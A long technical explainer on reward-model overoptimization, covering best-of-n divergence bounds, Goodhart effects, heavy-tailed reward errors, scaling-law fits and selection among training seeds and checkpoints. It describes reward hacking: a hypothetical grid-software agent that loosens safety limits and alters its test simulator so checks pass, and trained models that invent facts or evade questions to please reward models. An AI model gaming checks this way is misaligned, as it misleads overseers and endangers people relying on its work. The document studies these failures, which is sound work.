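|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.73 standard deviations to the average score, while the worst-case frequency of a rare harm rises almost tenfold. Suppose the proxy score is right except that it misses a defect that lowers quality by an average of 0.01 standard deviations per answer under the base distribution. With n candidates, the average loss from this defect could be up to 0.01 × n. The worst-case net gain is 1.44 at n = 10, peaks at about 1.76 near n = 40, falls to 1.51 at n = 100, and is below zero by n = 300. A developer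 who wants a guarantee against losses of this kind should therefore stop at a few dozen candidates, even though the average score is still rising.

The amount of training data also limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues model each possible response as having its own independent true reward. People have compared M pairs of responses, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. Choosing a response that nobody has compared brings no gain on average, so the whole gain comes from the relevant responses that have been compared, at most 2pM of them on average. The gain is therefore at most σ√(2 × log(1 + 2pM)), whatever the KL budget. With 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand relevant, log(1 + 2pM) is about 6.4, so raising the KL budget beyond 6.4 nats doesn't raise the limit. Doubling the data adds less than 0.7 nats to that figure. A real reward model generalizes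 from one response to similar ones, which Aouad and colleagues' model represents only through p.

### How much of the gain is real

The winner's score overstates its quality, as happened with Alice's best gene. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 points for quality and 4 points for the error. The score then has a standard deviation of 5 points, because the variances, 9 and 16, add up to 25. On average, 9/25, or 36%, of any difference in score between two answers is a difference in quality.

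With best-of-100, the winner scores on average 2.51 × 5 = 12.5 points above the base average, but its true quality is only 4.5 points above. The other 8 points are luck and would, on average, disappear if the same answer were scored again with an independent error. With a perfect scorer, the winner's true quality would be 2.51 × 3 = 7.5 points above average. With n = 1,000, the winner scores 16.2 points above average, and its true quality is 5.8 points above.

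The nats divide in the same proportion. In the distribution with the highest average score for a given KL divergence, 36% of the nats go to improving quality and 64% to selecting lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this pattern the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and *Embedded Agency* ranks it as the first of four forms to appear as optimization grows. The pattern wastes effort but does no harm, since true quality keeps rising with n.

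Mroueh shows that if the proxy score is never wrong by more than ε, the true gain differs from the proxy gain by at most 2ε times the total variation between the two distributions. Total variation is never more than 1, so the difference is at most 2ε. But a reward model can be very wrong about a few answers, and nobody knows how large ε must be to cover them.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where a few errors are enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for incomes and financial returns. The paper's central theorem is that if a score is heavy-tailed with a finite average under the base distribution, then for any target average and any positive limit on KL divergence from the base, some distribution reaches the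 target within the limit.

The proof constructs this distribution by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outcomes add at least c to the average, because each scores at least t. The divergence in nats is roughly c/t times the log of the density ratio. With a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

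For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. The error then has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87, and it exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion answers. If a policy produces errors that large once in a thousand answers and otherwise behaves like the base model, its average score rises by about 15 points. The divergence is 0.02 nats, a tenth of the most that best-of-2 can produce. At the same divergence, the average of a score with Gaussian-like tails could rise by at most 0.2 standard deviations. If the threshold is a million instead, and the policy exceeds it once in 100,000 answers, the average rises by the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

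Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward is light-tailed, a divergence close to zero keeps its average close to that of the base model. So a policy can have a huge proxy score and a tiny KL divergence with no gain in quality. Such a policy would also be hard to notice. In the first version of the example, someone who read 100 answers would have a 90% chance of seeing only ordinary ones.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but reinforcement learning may not find them. When training subtracts a KL penalty from the score, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the divergence grow, in which case true reward can grow too. They are more pessimistic about training to a fixed KL. They argue informally that the model can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the score, and how extreme those errors are. Once the average score is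 large, the model loses less score by giving up quality than by exploiting errors less often.

If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar split for a rule that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does when n is large. As the threshold rises, the average true reward grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough, but falls back to the base level if the error's tail is heavy and much heavier than that of true reward. In the second case, a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error rather than from a good answer with a moderate error.

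Best-of-n with a modest n is much safer than the theorem's policies, because it needs about a billion candidates to raise an outcome's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Best-of-100 would return an error above 10,000 at most once in ten billion selections. In the same example, it raises the average error only from 1.5 to 6.3. Outcomes with a combined base probability of one in 10,000 can make up at most 1% of best-of-100 results, however extreme their scores are.

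If the error is independent of true quality, a better answer always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. The winner's average quality is therefore at least the base average for every n, even with the heaviest tails. Selection may still bring no improvement.

The gain in quality from best-of-n can shrink or disappear as n grows. Suppose true quality is normally distributed and the score is exact, except that one answer in a thousand has a glitch, unrelated to quality, that adds 100 points. The winner's quality is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean at n = 10 and 2.3 at n = 100. At n = 1,000 it is only 1.4, because 63% of pools contain at least one glitched answer, and a glitched answer then wins. If glitched answers were also five standard deviations worse than average, best-of-1,000 would give answers 1.8 standard deviations worse than the base model's. Average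 quality can fall below the base model's in this way only if the scoring errors depend on quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to actual reward models, using two with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random word fragments with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores on random fragments were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, using a method designed for finding jailbreaks. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 but require a divergence of 13.35 nats, because the chat model was so unlikely to write it. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out larger errors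 elsewhere.

Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed and the score is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of average quality. Those answers' scores have noise with a standard deviation of 2 that averages zero at every level of quality. An extremely high score almost always belongs to one of these middling answers, so however high the threshold, the accepted answers' mean quality is at most one standard deviation above average. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between error and quality explains why experiments find overoptimization even though the reward models they tested have light tails.

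One suggested remedy is to bound the reward, with the warning that a trading system whose rewards are clipped has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limits. Compressing the scale would not change best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. A hard cap does help, because answers above the cap tie. If the developer breaks ties at random, best-of-n stops selecting among those answers and becomes a pass/fail test with a fixed ceiling on its divergence.

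### Is there a point beyond which harm is likely?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies when optimizing an imperfect objective leads to disaster. Its main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy reward must carry about the true reward for an agent to stay above a safety threshold, assuming the agent knows its environment fully and maximizes the proxy completely. The paper does not give a number of candidates or nats of divergence beyond which harm becomes likely.

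One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. An agent that acts at random will do little damage, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. A highly capable agent might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid that particular trick, but there are too many others to list.

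The theorem assumes that each outcome has its own independent reward. The information the proxy must carry about the designer's preferences is at least the product of two factors. The first is the KL divergence between two coins, where the first coin lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and the second with probability slightly above the value of optimizing an arbitrary objective. The second factor is one divided by the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any given outcome. If the two coins' probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, the first factor is about 4 bits. If no outcome can be attained with probability above one in a million, the proxy must then carry at least about 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and expect the second factor to remain very large for a coding agent.

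The KL divergence in this formula measures how much the designer must specify, not how far the agent has moved from a base distribution, so a developer can't compare it with log n. Another theorem does involve such a distance. It concerns an agent that maximizes weighted proxy reward minus its divergence from the best uninformed policies. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive weight on reward let the agent do better than the uninformed policies, provided that those policies differ in how well they work. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem doesn't give the right weight or the number of nats it corresponds to.

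For best-of-n, the factor-n limit gives a numerical bound on how often a harm occurs if its probability under the base distribution is known. To raise an event's probability from p to h, n must be at least log(1−h)/log(1−p). A one-in-a-million harm can't reach 1% of outputs with fewer than about 10,050 candidates, for which log n is 9.2 nats. Estimating p is hard because, to be 95% confident that a harm occurs less than once in a million answers, a developer would need about three million answers from the base model without any cases of it.

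## How much true reward does optimization gain and then lose per nat?

In the formula that fits best-of-n experiments, three-quarters of the largest possible gain in true reward comes from the first quarter of the nats needed to reach it. Each further nat adds less until the peak, after which each one reduces true reward. Reinforcement learning has a similar curve, but spread over many more nats. The position of the peak depends on the reward model, its training data and the optimization method.

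The square-root limit is the most that a given number of nats can add to average true reward. How much of that gain optimizing against a real reward model achieves has to be measured.

### A large reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of the whole curve, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Their main base model had 1.2 billion parameters and had been trained on human-written examples to follow instructions. They used it to generate 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, and always labeled the answer that the 6-billion-parameter gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

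They then optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as the divergence grew. They shifted the scores to give the base model an average of zero and scaled the gold score to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

Results vary a lot between questions, and a smooth curve appears only after averaging over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", scored by a proxy with 12 million parameters, the best-of-10 winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which had a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge".

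Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n by trying different forms on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results accurately. This makes the formula more credible than a curve fitted after the fact. However, the gold model only approximates what people want, and the experiment can't measure the further losses this gap would add when optimizing against human labels.

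### Where best-of-n peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Under best-of-n, the gain in gold score is

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each reward model. Since d² is the divergence, this is the same as α × √KL − β × KL. The gain grows with the square root of the nats, while the loss grows in direct proportion to them, so the loss must eventually overtake it.

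The slope of R with respect to d is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The peak therefore lies at α²/(4β²) nats. Putting that value of d into the formula gives a peak gain of α²/(2β) − α²/(4β) = α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the peak.)

The table uses the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2. The last column is the slope of the curve at each point, 1/(2d) − 0.2.

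| Candidates (n) | Divergence in nats | Gain in gold score | Share of peak gain | Change in gold score per further nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 32% | +0.94 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 72% | +0.22 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 94% | +0.06 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | 93% | −0.04 |
| 200 billion | 25.00 | 0 | 0% | −0.10 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer loses little by stopping early. With these constants, going from 100 candidates to 1,400 takes 14 times as much compute and increases the gain by 6%.

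The peak's position is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the peak would fall at about 12 candidates and the peak gain would be half as large. If β were 0.1, the peak would be at 25 nats. Reaching it would take about 200 billion candidates, so nobody using best-of-n would see the decline.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as two different kinds of failure. The proxy score also grows roughly in proportion to d, and α measures how much of that early growth the gold score shares. The shortfall is the regressional effect, in which selection partly favors answers whose proxy scores are too high by chance. If gold scores are roughly normal, the square-root limit keeps α at or below √2, about 1.41, so a value of 1 would be about 70% of that limit.

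They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might learn to reward length, and selection would then favor answers that are too long. β fell smoothly as the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

The size of the model being optimized mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter base model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

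### The curve for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula:

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The slope is now α − β × log d − β, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain peaks there, at a height of β × d. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79. In the experiments α was about the same for every proxy size, so β alone determined the differences between reward models.

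The logarithm makes the decline gentler than under best-of-n. If we measure the nats as a multiple of the number at the peak, the constants cancel out:

| Nats used, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Same | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

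The first row is less reliable for reinforcement learning. The formula has an infinite slope in d at zero, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there. They tried a version with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope, but its predictions at larger divergences were substantially worse.

Under the formula, collecting new human comparisons during training can also increase the gain. If a developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one, the total gain rises by β × d × log k, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances add up. With β = 0.5 and the peak distance of 2.7, four rounds would add 1.9 to a gain of 1.36. The extra gain comes entirely from the β term, and retraining doesn't reduce the regressional losses. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short.

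### Why reinforcement learning uses more nats

The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with log n, but in reinforcement learning each step changes the model the previous step produced. Without a penalty on divergence, the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Much of that movement may have nothing to do with quality. Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with a phrase that the base model uses once in a thousand answers, and that the phrase affects neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The divergence rises by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, with no gain in either score. Best-of-n would leave the phrase's frequency at one in a thousand answers, because the phrase doesn't affect which answer is selected.

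Changes like this are why Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, as in the earlier summarization project. Reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

Aminian and colleagues note that best-of-n often achieves a higher win rate than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same KL divergence. According to OpenAI's 2022 post, this advantage holds for small budgets, but reinforcement learning needs far less computing at large ones.

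Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, examined how answers change as each of the two methods moves a model away from its base distribution. They optimized small Qwen and Llama models against reward models built on the same two families, and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. To find which features of the answers raised the proxy score without raising the gold score, they removed one feature at a time from the finished answers and rescored them. With a Qwen model and a Qwen reward model, formatting such as lists and headings accounted for 35% of the proxy gain that had no matching gold gain after reinforcement learning, and none of it after best-of-n.

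Reinforcement learning also changed how the models answered questions. Before training, the Qwen and Llama models left 10% and 21% of simple factual questions unanswered. After training against the Llama reward model, they left 67% and 98% unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead. After training against the Qwen reward model, they invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95%. Neither reward model checked facts. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and the Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail.

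Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, a common safeguard, raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty only made the model stop diverging sooner, so it affected true reward the same way as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the model. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

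### Is there a usual budget?

The best-known figure is about 10 nats, the point at which true reward began to fall in OpenAI's reinforcement learning. It applies to one laboratory's systems in 2022, and Hilton and Gao hoped to optimize much further with better reward models and training methods.

More recent runs have gone further without a collapse, and some in the study by Wang and colleagues reached 64 nats. In the first of their runs, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, while the proxy score kept rising. The share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. At the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing of trained model and reward model, but the gold score had fallen from its peak by at most 0.10 standard deviations.

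Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which is consistent with the idea that a penalty works like early stopping. With a penalty one-fifth as strong, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations. With penalties two and ten times as strong, it fell by no more than 0.007. Their models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Other recent work still finds a decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training with rewards from a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks in each answer. In a medical task, the gold score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% near step 240, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gold score was below its peak, and in a science task it had fallen by 22 points. These results are reported by training step, so they don't show the KL divergence at which the decline began.

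At the other extreme, a reward model can be accurate enough that best-of-n shows no peak. *APLOT* (2025) describes a way of training reward models and tests it on 300 prompts unlike those in the training data. The gold score of the selected answers rose steadily over the entire range of divergences tested. The best-of-n formula predicts this when β is small, because the peak is then beyond any practical n.

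Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using three such methods and seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With loose constraints, the models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the three methods.

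Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these win rates and found that it had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so we can't tell from their data which formula is right for these methods. Training loss and accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate, so they weren't much help in finding the peak.

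Part of the cause is that preference pairs give no information about answers that appear in no pair. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the data consist of two judgments: one judge prefers the first answer to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. If the starting model gives those two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is smallest whenever the trained model does too, however small that probability is. A model that always gives the third answer therefore fits the data as well as one that gives each of the first two half the time.

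### Setting the budget by the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but they found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, while training on 8,000 different ones did.

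The limits on gain that Aouad and colleagues derived suggest that, with M comparisons, the best achievable gain should grow roughly like the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or the KL budget. To test how the gain depends on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies built on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

For training, they sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. Smaller datasets used fewer prompts, down to 600 comparisons from two prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n for many values of n up to 8,192, a divergence of about 8 nats. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold score over all values of n.

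With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. With the larger proxies, √log M explained 97% to 99%. The fit was looser, at about 95% to 96%, when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy enough to flip a third of them.

The evidence clearly rules out gains that grow in proportion to the data or to its square root, but it is weaker on the exact form of the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and a statistical test found no significant difference between that fit and the one in √log M. For the two larger proxies, √log M fit significantly better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises by only 40%, so experiments need high precision to tell such similar curves apart.

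Aouad and colleagues also repeated the tests with the exponential weights of soft best-of-n, applied to all 8,192 responses at once, to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The fits were almost identical to those for best-of-n. But the team did not train a model by reinforcement learning, so the experiment gives little evidence about the extra nats that real training uses.

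They recommend setting the KL budget near log(p × M), where p is again the fraction of responses relevant to a prompt. A smaller budget gives up possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/100, the budget would be 8.0 nats, or best-of-n with about 8,000 candidates. With p = 1/1,000, it would be 5.7 nats, or about 800 candidates. Nobody can measure p directly for a real reward model, since it stands for how well a preference learned on one prompt carries over to others.

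For p = 1/100, the theory proves that the achievable gain grows like the square root of the budget up to at least 2.0 nats and stops growing by 8.7 nats, which leaves a wide gap. The experiments measured the peak's height at each dataset size, but the fits don't test its location. The advice is therefore a reasonable starting point for a search over n, but a developer would still have to check the true reward at smaller and larger n.

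Wang and colleagues independently tested the value of data using best-of-64 selection, which diverges from the base distribution by at most 3.2 nats. With reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, the gold score rose 58% as much as the proxy score. The proportion was 75% with 20,000 comparisons and 83% with 80,000. More training data for the reward model thus produced more real improvement for the same number of nats.

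### Setting the number of candidates by the reward model's error

A developer can also start from how wrong the reward model is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this by ε, the square root of the proxy's average squared error on answers from the base model. They compare the average true reward of best-of-n with that of an ideal policy, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Apart from constant factors, the shortfall is at most

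C × log(1/ε²)/n + √n × ε

C measures how far the ideal policy is from the base model. It is the ratio of the ideal policy's density to the base model's, averaged under the ideal policy. If the base model is right one time in ten, and the ideal policy gives only correct answers in the base model's proportions, C is 10.

The first term is the risk that the pool contains no answer as good as the ideal policy's, and it falls as n grows. The second term follows from the factor-n limit. Selection can multiply the average squared error by at most n, so the average error under the new distribution is at most √n × ε. The best n grows roughly in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3). If the reward model's error is one-tenth as large, the best n is between four and five times as large, which is about 1.5 more nats.

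Pass/fail tasks are easier because any correct answer will do. Huang and colleagues prove that the first term then shrinks exponentially, like e^(−n/C), so n only needs to be about C × log(1/ε). If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, that is 46 candidates, or at most 2.9 nats. At 10,000 candidates the second term, √n × ε, reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, and the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow like √n × ε, so the bound is not simply pessimistic.

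They tested best-of-8,192 with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and four reward models of different sizes. The benchmarks were school mathematics (GSM8K), parts of the MMLU exam and harder mathematics problems (MATH). All 12 results use the same budget of about 8 nats. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the base model, in percent.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
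|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

On GSM8K, 8 nats of selection greatly improved accuracy with the two strongest reward models. With the weakest, accuracy rose at first as n increased but fell below the base model's by 8 nats. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on two of the three tasks, so size alone did not determine the outcome. The MMLU figures are uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the −5.6 there could be due to chance.

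Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the amount of computing from the strength of optimization. It penalizes the average density ratio instead of the average of its logarithm, so it penalizes making a rare answer very likely much more heavily than a KL penalty does. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, the method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the two strongest, it did about as well as best-of-n or slightly worse. The method therefore helps most when a developer has a poor reward model or doesn't know how good it is.

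### Finding the peak in practice

Huang and colleagues point out that a developer may have no way to know the n at which overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show how to find it on average, given a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Their condition for the peak has a simple meaning. True reward stops rising at the n where, among the winners of best-of-n, a higher proxy rank no longer goes with a higher true reward. (The exact quantity is the covariance between true reward and the logarithm of the rank.)

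To test this, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies (44 million parameters) on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model. In some runs they made a quarter of the labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the true reward had a clear peak, and the method found it. With others, selection lowered the true reward from the start, so the best choice was n = 1, which means no selection.

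In a separate simulation, the proxy exactly matched the true reward except in the top 5% of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-n had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a theorem that, as n grows, true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. They state this for every bounded true reward, which is too strong. For example, suppose that answers at proxy rank u, where u runs from 0 to 1, have an average true reward of u − u^10 + u^100. The average under best-of-n is then n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100), which turns twice. It rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 near n = 26, and then climbs toward 1.

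The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank increases. This is plausible for a reward model that is reliable over most of its range and fails only at the top. Without that assumption, a developer who sees true reward fall between two values of n can't be sure that it will keep falling.

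## When is choosing a seed or checkpoint a best-of-n draw, and how many draws are taken?

The proof of the log n bound puts no conditions on what a candidate is, so it also applies when a developer trains five models and releases the highest-scoring one. To use the bound, the developer has to decide what the base distribution is.

### Seeds of one recipe

Because the seed can vary, a training recipe determines a distribution over models, just as a language model and a question determine a distribution over answers. If a developer trains n models that differ only in their seeds, each is an independent draw from that distribution. The bound then applies directly, with that distribution as the base.

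Suppose one run in 100 of a recipe gives a model that invents drug dosages. If the developer trains five seeds and keeps the best, the released model has this flaw at most 4.9% of the time, however strongly the test favors flawed models. The divergence from the base distribution is at most log 5, or 1.61 nats. Because the draws are independent, the sharper bound of log n − (n−1)/n also applies, which lowers the limit to 0.81 nats.

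Selection also can't produce a model that the recipe couldn't have produced. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about answers. If a flaw appears in one run in a million, a pool of five seeds almost certainly doesn't contain it.

Choosing one of n models makes any given answer at most n times as likely, averaged over repeated runs of training and selection. If models from a training recipe give a certain answer 1% of the time on average, a model chosen from five gives it at most 5% of the time on average. That 5% might mean that one chosen model in 20 gives the answer every time and the rest never do. An unlucky draw therefore affects every user of the released model, whereas in best-of-n sampling of answers it spoils only one answer.

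Each training run is a draw, and the seed number does not fully determine its outcome. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes a test of this with 1-billion-parameter models. The researchers repeated an existing pretraining run twice on their own hardware with the same seed, code and data. They gave all the resulting models the same safety training and measured how often each failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

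Rerunning a training job with the same seed gives something close to a fresh draw, so a developer should count it as another candidate. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.985 between two models built on the same pretraining run, but at only 0.844 between models from repeated runs of one seed, which is close to the 0.814 between models from different seeds. The two repeats on the same hardware correlated at only 0.851. Repeated runs differ because processors do not carry out parallel calculations in exactly the same order each time, and the tiny differences grow over a long run.

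Pretraining is expensive, so a developer may instead repeat only the post-training of one pretrained model with different seeds. The resulting models resemble each other because they start from the same weights, but both limits (1.61 and 0.81 nats for five candidates) still hold.

Models that differ only in their post-training seed vary less than models from separate complete runs. In the jailbreak study, 49% of the variance in how often models fail to refuse came from the data recipe, 32% from the pretraining run and 19% from the post-training seed. Within one recipe, the post-training seed therefore accounts for about 37% of the variance. If the rates are roughly normal, choosing among five post-training seeds would shift the rate about 60% as far as choosing among five complete runs. These shares are rough, since the interval for the pretraining run's share is 16% to 59%.

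### Checkpoints of one run

The checkpoints of one run are also correlated, but they don't have a common distribution, because a model halfway through training differs systematically from a finished one. The factor-of-n bound therefore holds only relative to a random pick among the same checkpoints, not relative to the final checkpoint, which the developer would have released without selection.

For example, suppose a developer saves four checkpoints, and the flaw is answering harmful requests. Suppose also that models learn to refuse these requests during training and never forget.

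| Checkpoint | Share of runs in which it has the flaw |
|---|---|
| After a quarter of training | 30% |
| After half | 10% |
| After three quarters | 2% |
| Final | 0.1% |

The developer picks the checkpoint with a helpfulness test that lowers the score for every refusal. Whenever any checkpoint has the flaw, a flawed one scores highest, so the released model has the flaw in 30% of runs. A random pick among the four would have it in 10.5% of runs, the average of the four rates. Selection therefore multiplies the rate by 2.9, which is within the maximum factor of 4.

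The selected checkpoint's flaw rate is 30%, which is 300 times the final checkpoint's rate of 0.1%. The divergence between these rates is 1.46 nats, more than log 4 (1.39). If the final checkpoint's rate were one in a billion, the ratio would be 300 million with the same four candidates.

If a developer knows the flaw's rate at each checkpoint, the sum of those rates, 42.1% in this example, is an upper bound on the chance that the selected checkpoint has the flaw. The rate at the end of training alone gives no bound. The formula for independent draws doesn't apply to checkpoints, so the safe bound on the divergence is the full log n.

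In real training, the final checkpoint can also be worse than an earlier one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. When they trained models on medical data instead, stopping earlier kept them from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases.

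Tang, Chen and He (2026) also use the random pick as their baseline in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They study the gap between a model's score on a limited set of prompts and its true value when a developer uses the same prompts to choose the model. For M checkpoints fixed in advance, their base is the uniform distribution over those M, so choosing one checkpoint with certainty has a divergence of exactly log M.

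The limit for seeds is smaller because it compares the winner with a fresh run of the recipe. For five particular models, always choosing the best diverges from choosing one at random by 1.61 nats. Averaged over the sets of five models that the recipe could produce, the winner's distribution diverges from that of a fresh run by at most 0.81 nats.

In the theorem by Tang and colleagues, the margin for sampling error is proportional to √(KL + log(8/δ)), where δ is the chance that the limit fails. At 95% confidence, choosing among 40 checkpoints makes this margin 31% wider than picking one at random would. The developer would need about 73% more prompts to offset this.

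### Selecting more than once

Developers often choose among runs before training is finished. Suppose a developer divides training into five stages. In the first, eight runs start from the same model with different seeds, and the developer keeps the best. In each later stage, eight new runs continue from the best run of the previous stage.

In each stage, selection makes any given result at most eight times as likely as it would be in a single unselected continuation. These factors multiply because each stage starts from the result selected in the previous one. After five stages, a sequence of results can be up to 8^5, or 32,768, times as likely as in a single run without selection. The nats add across stages, as they do when a model selects each block of an answer separately.

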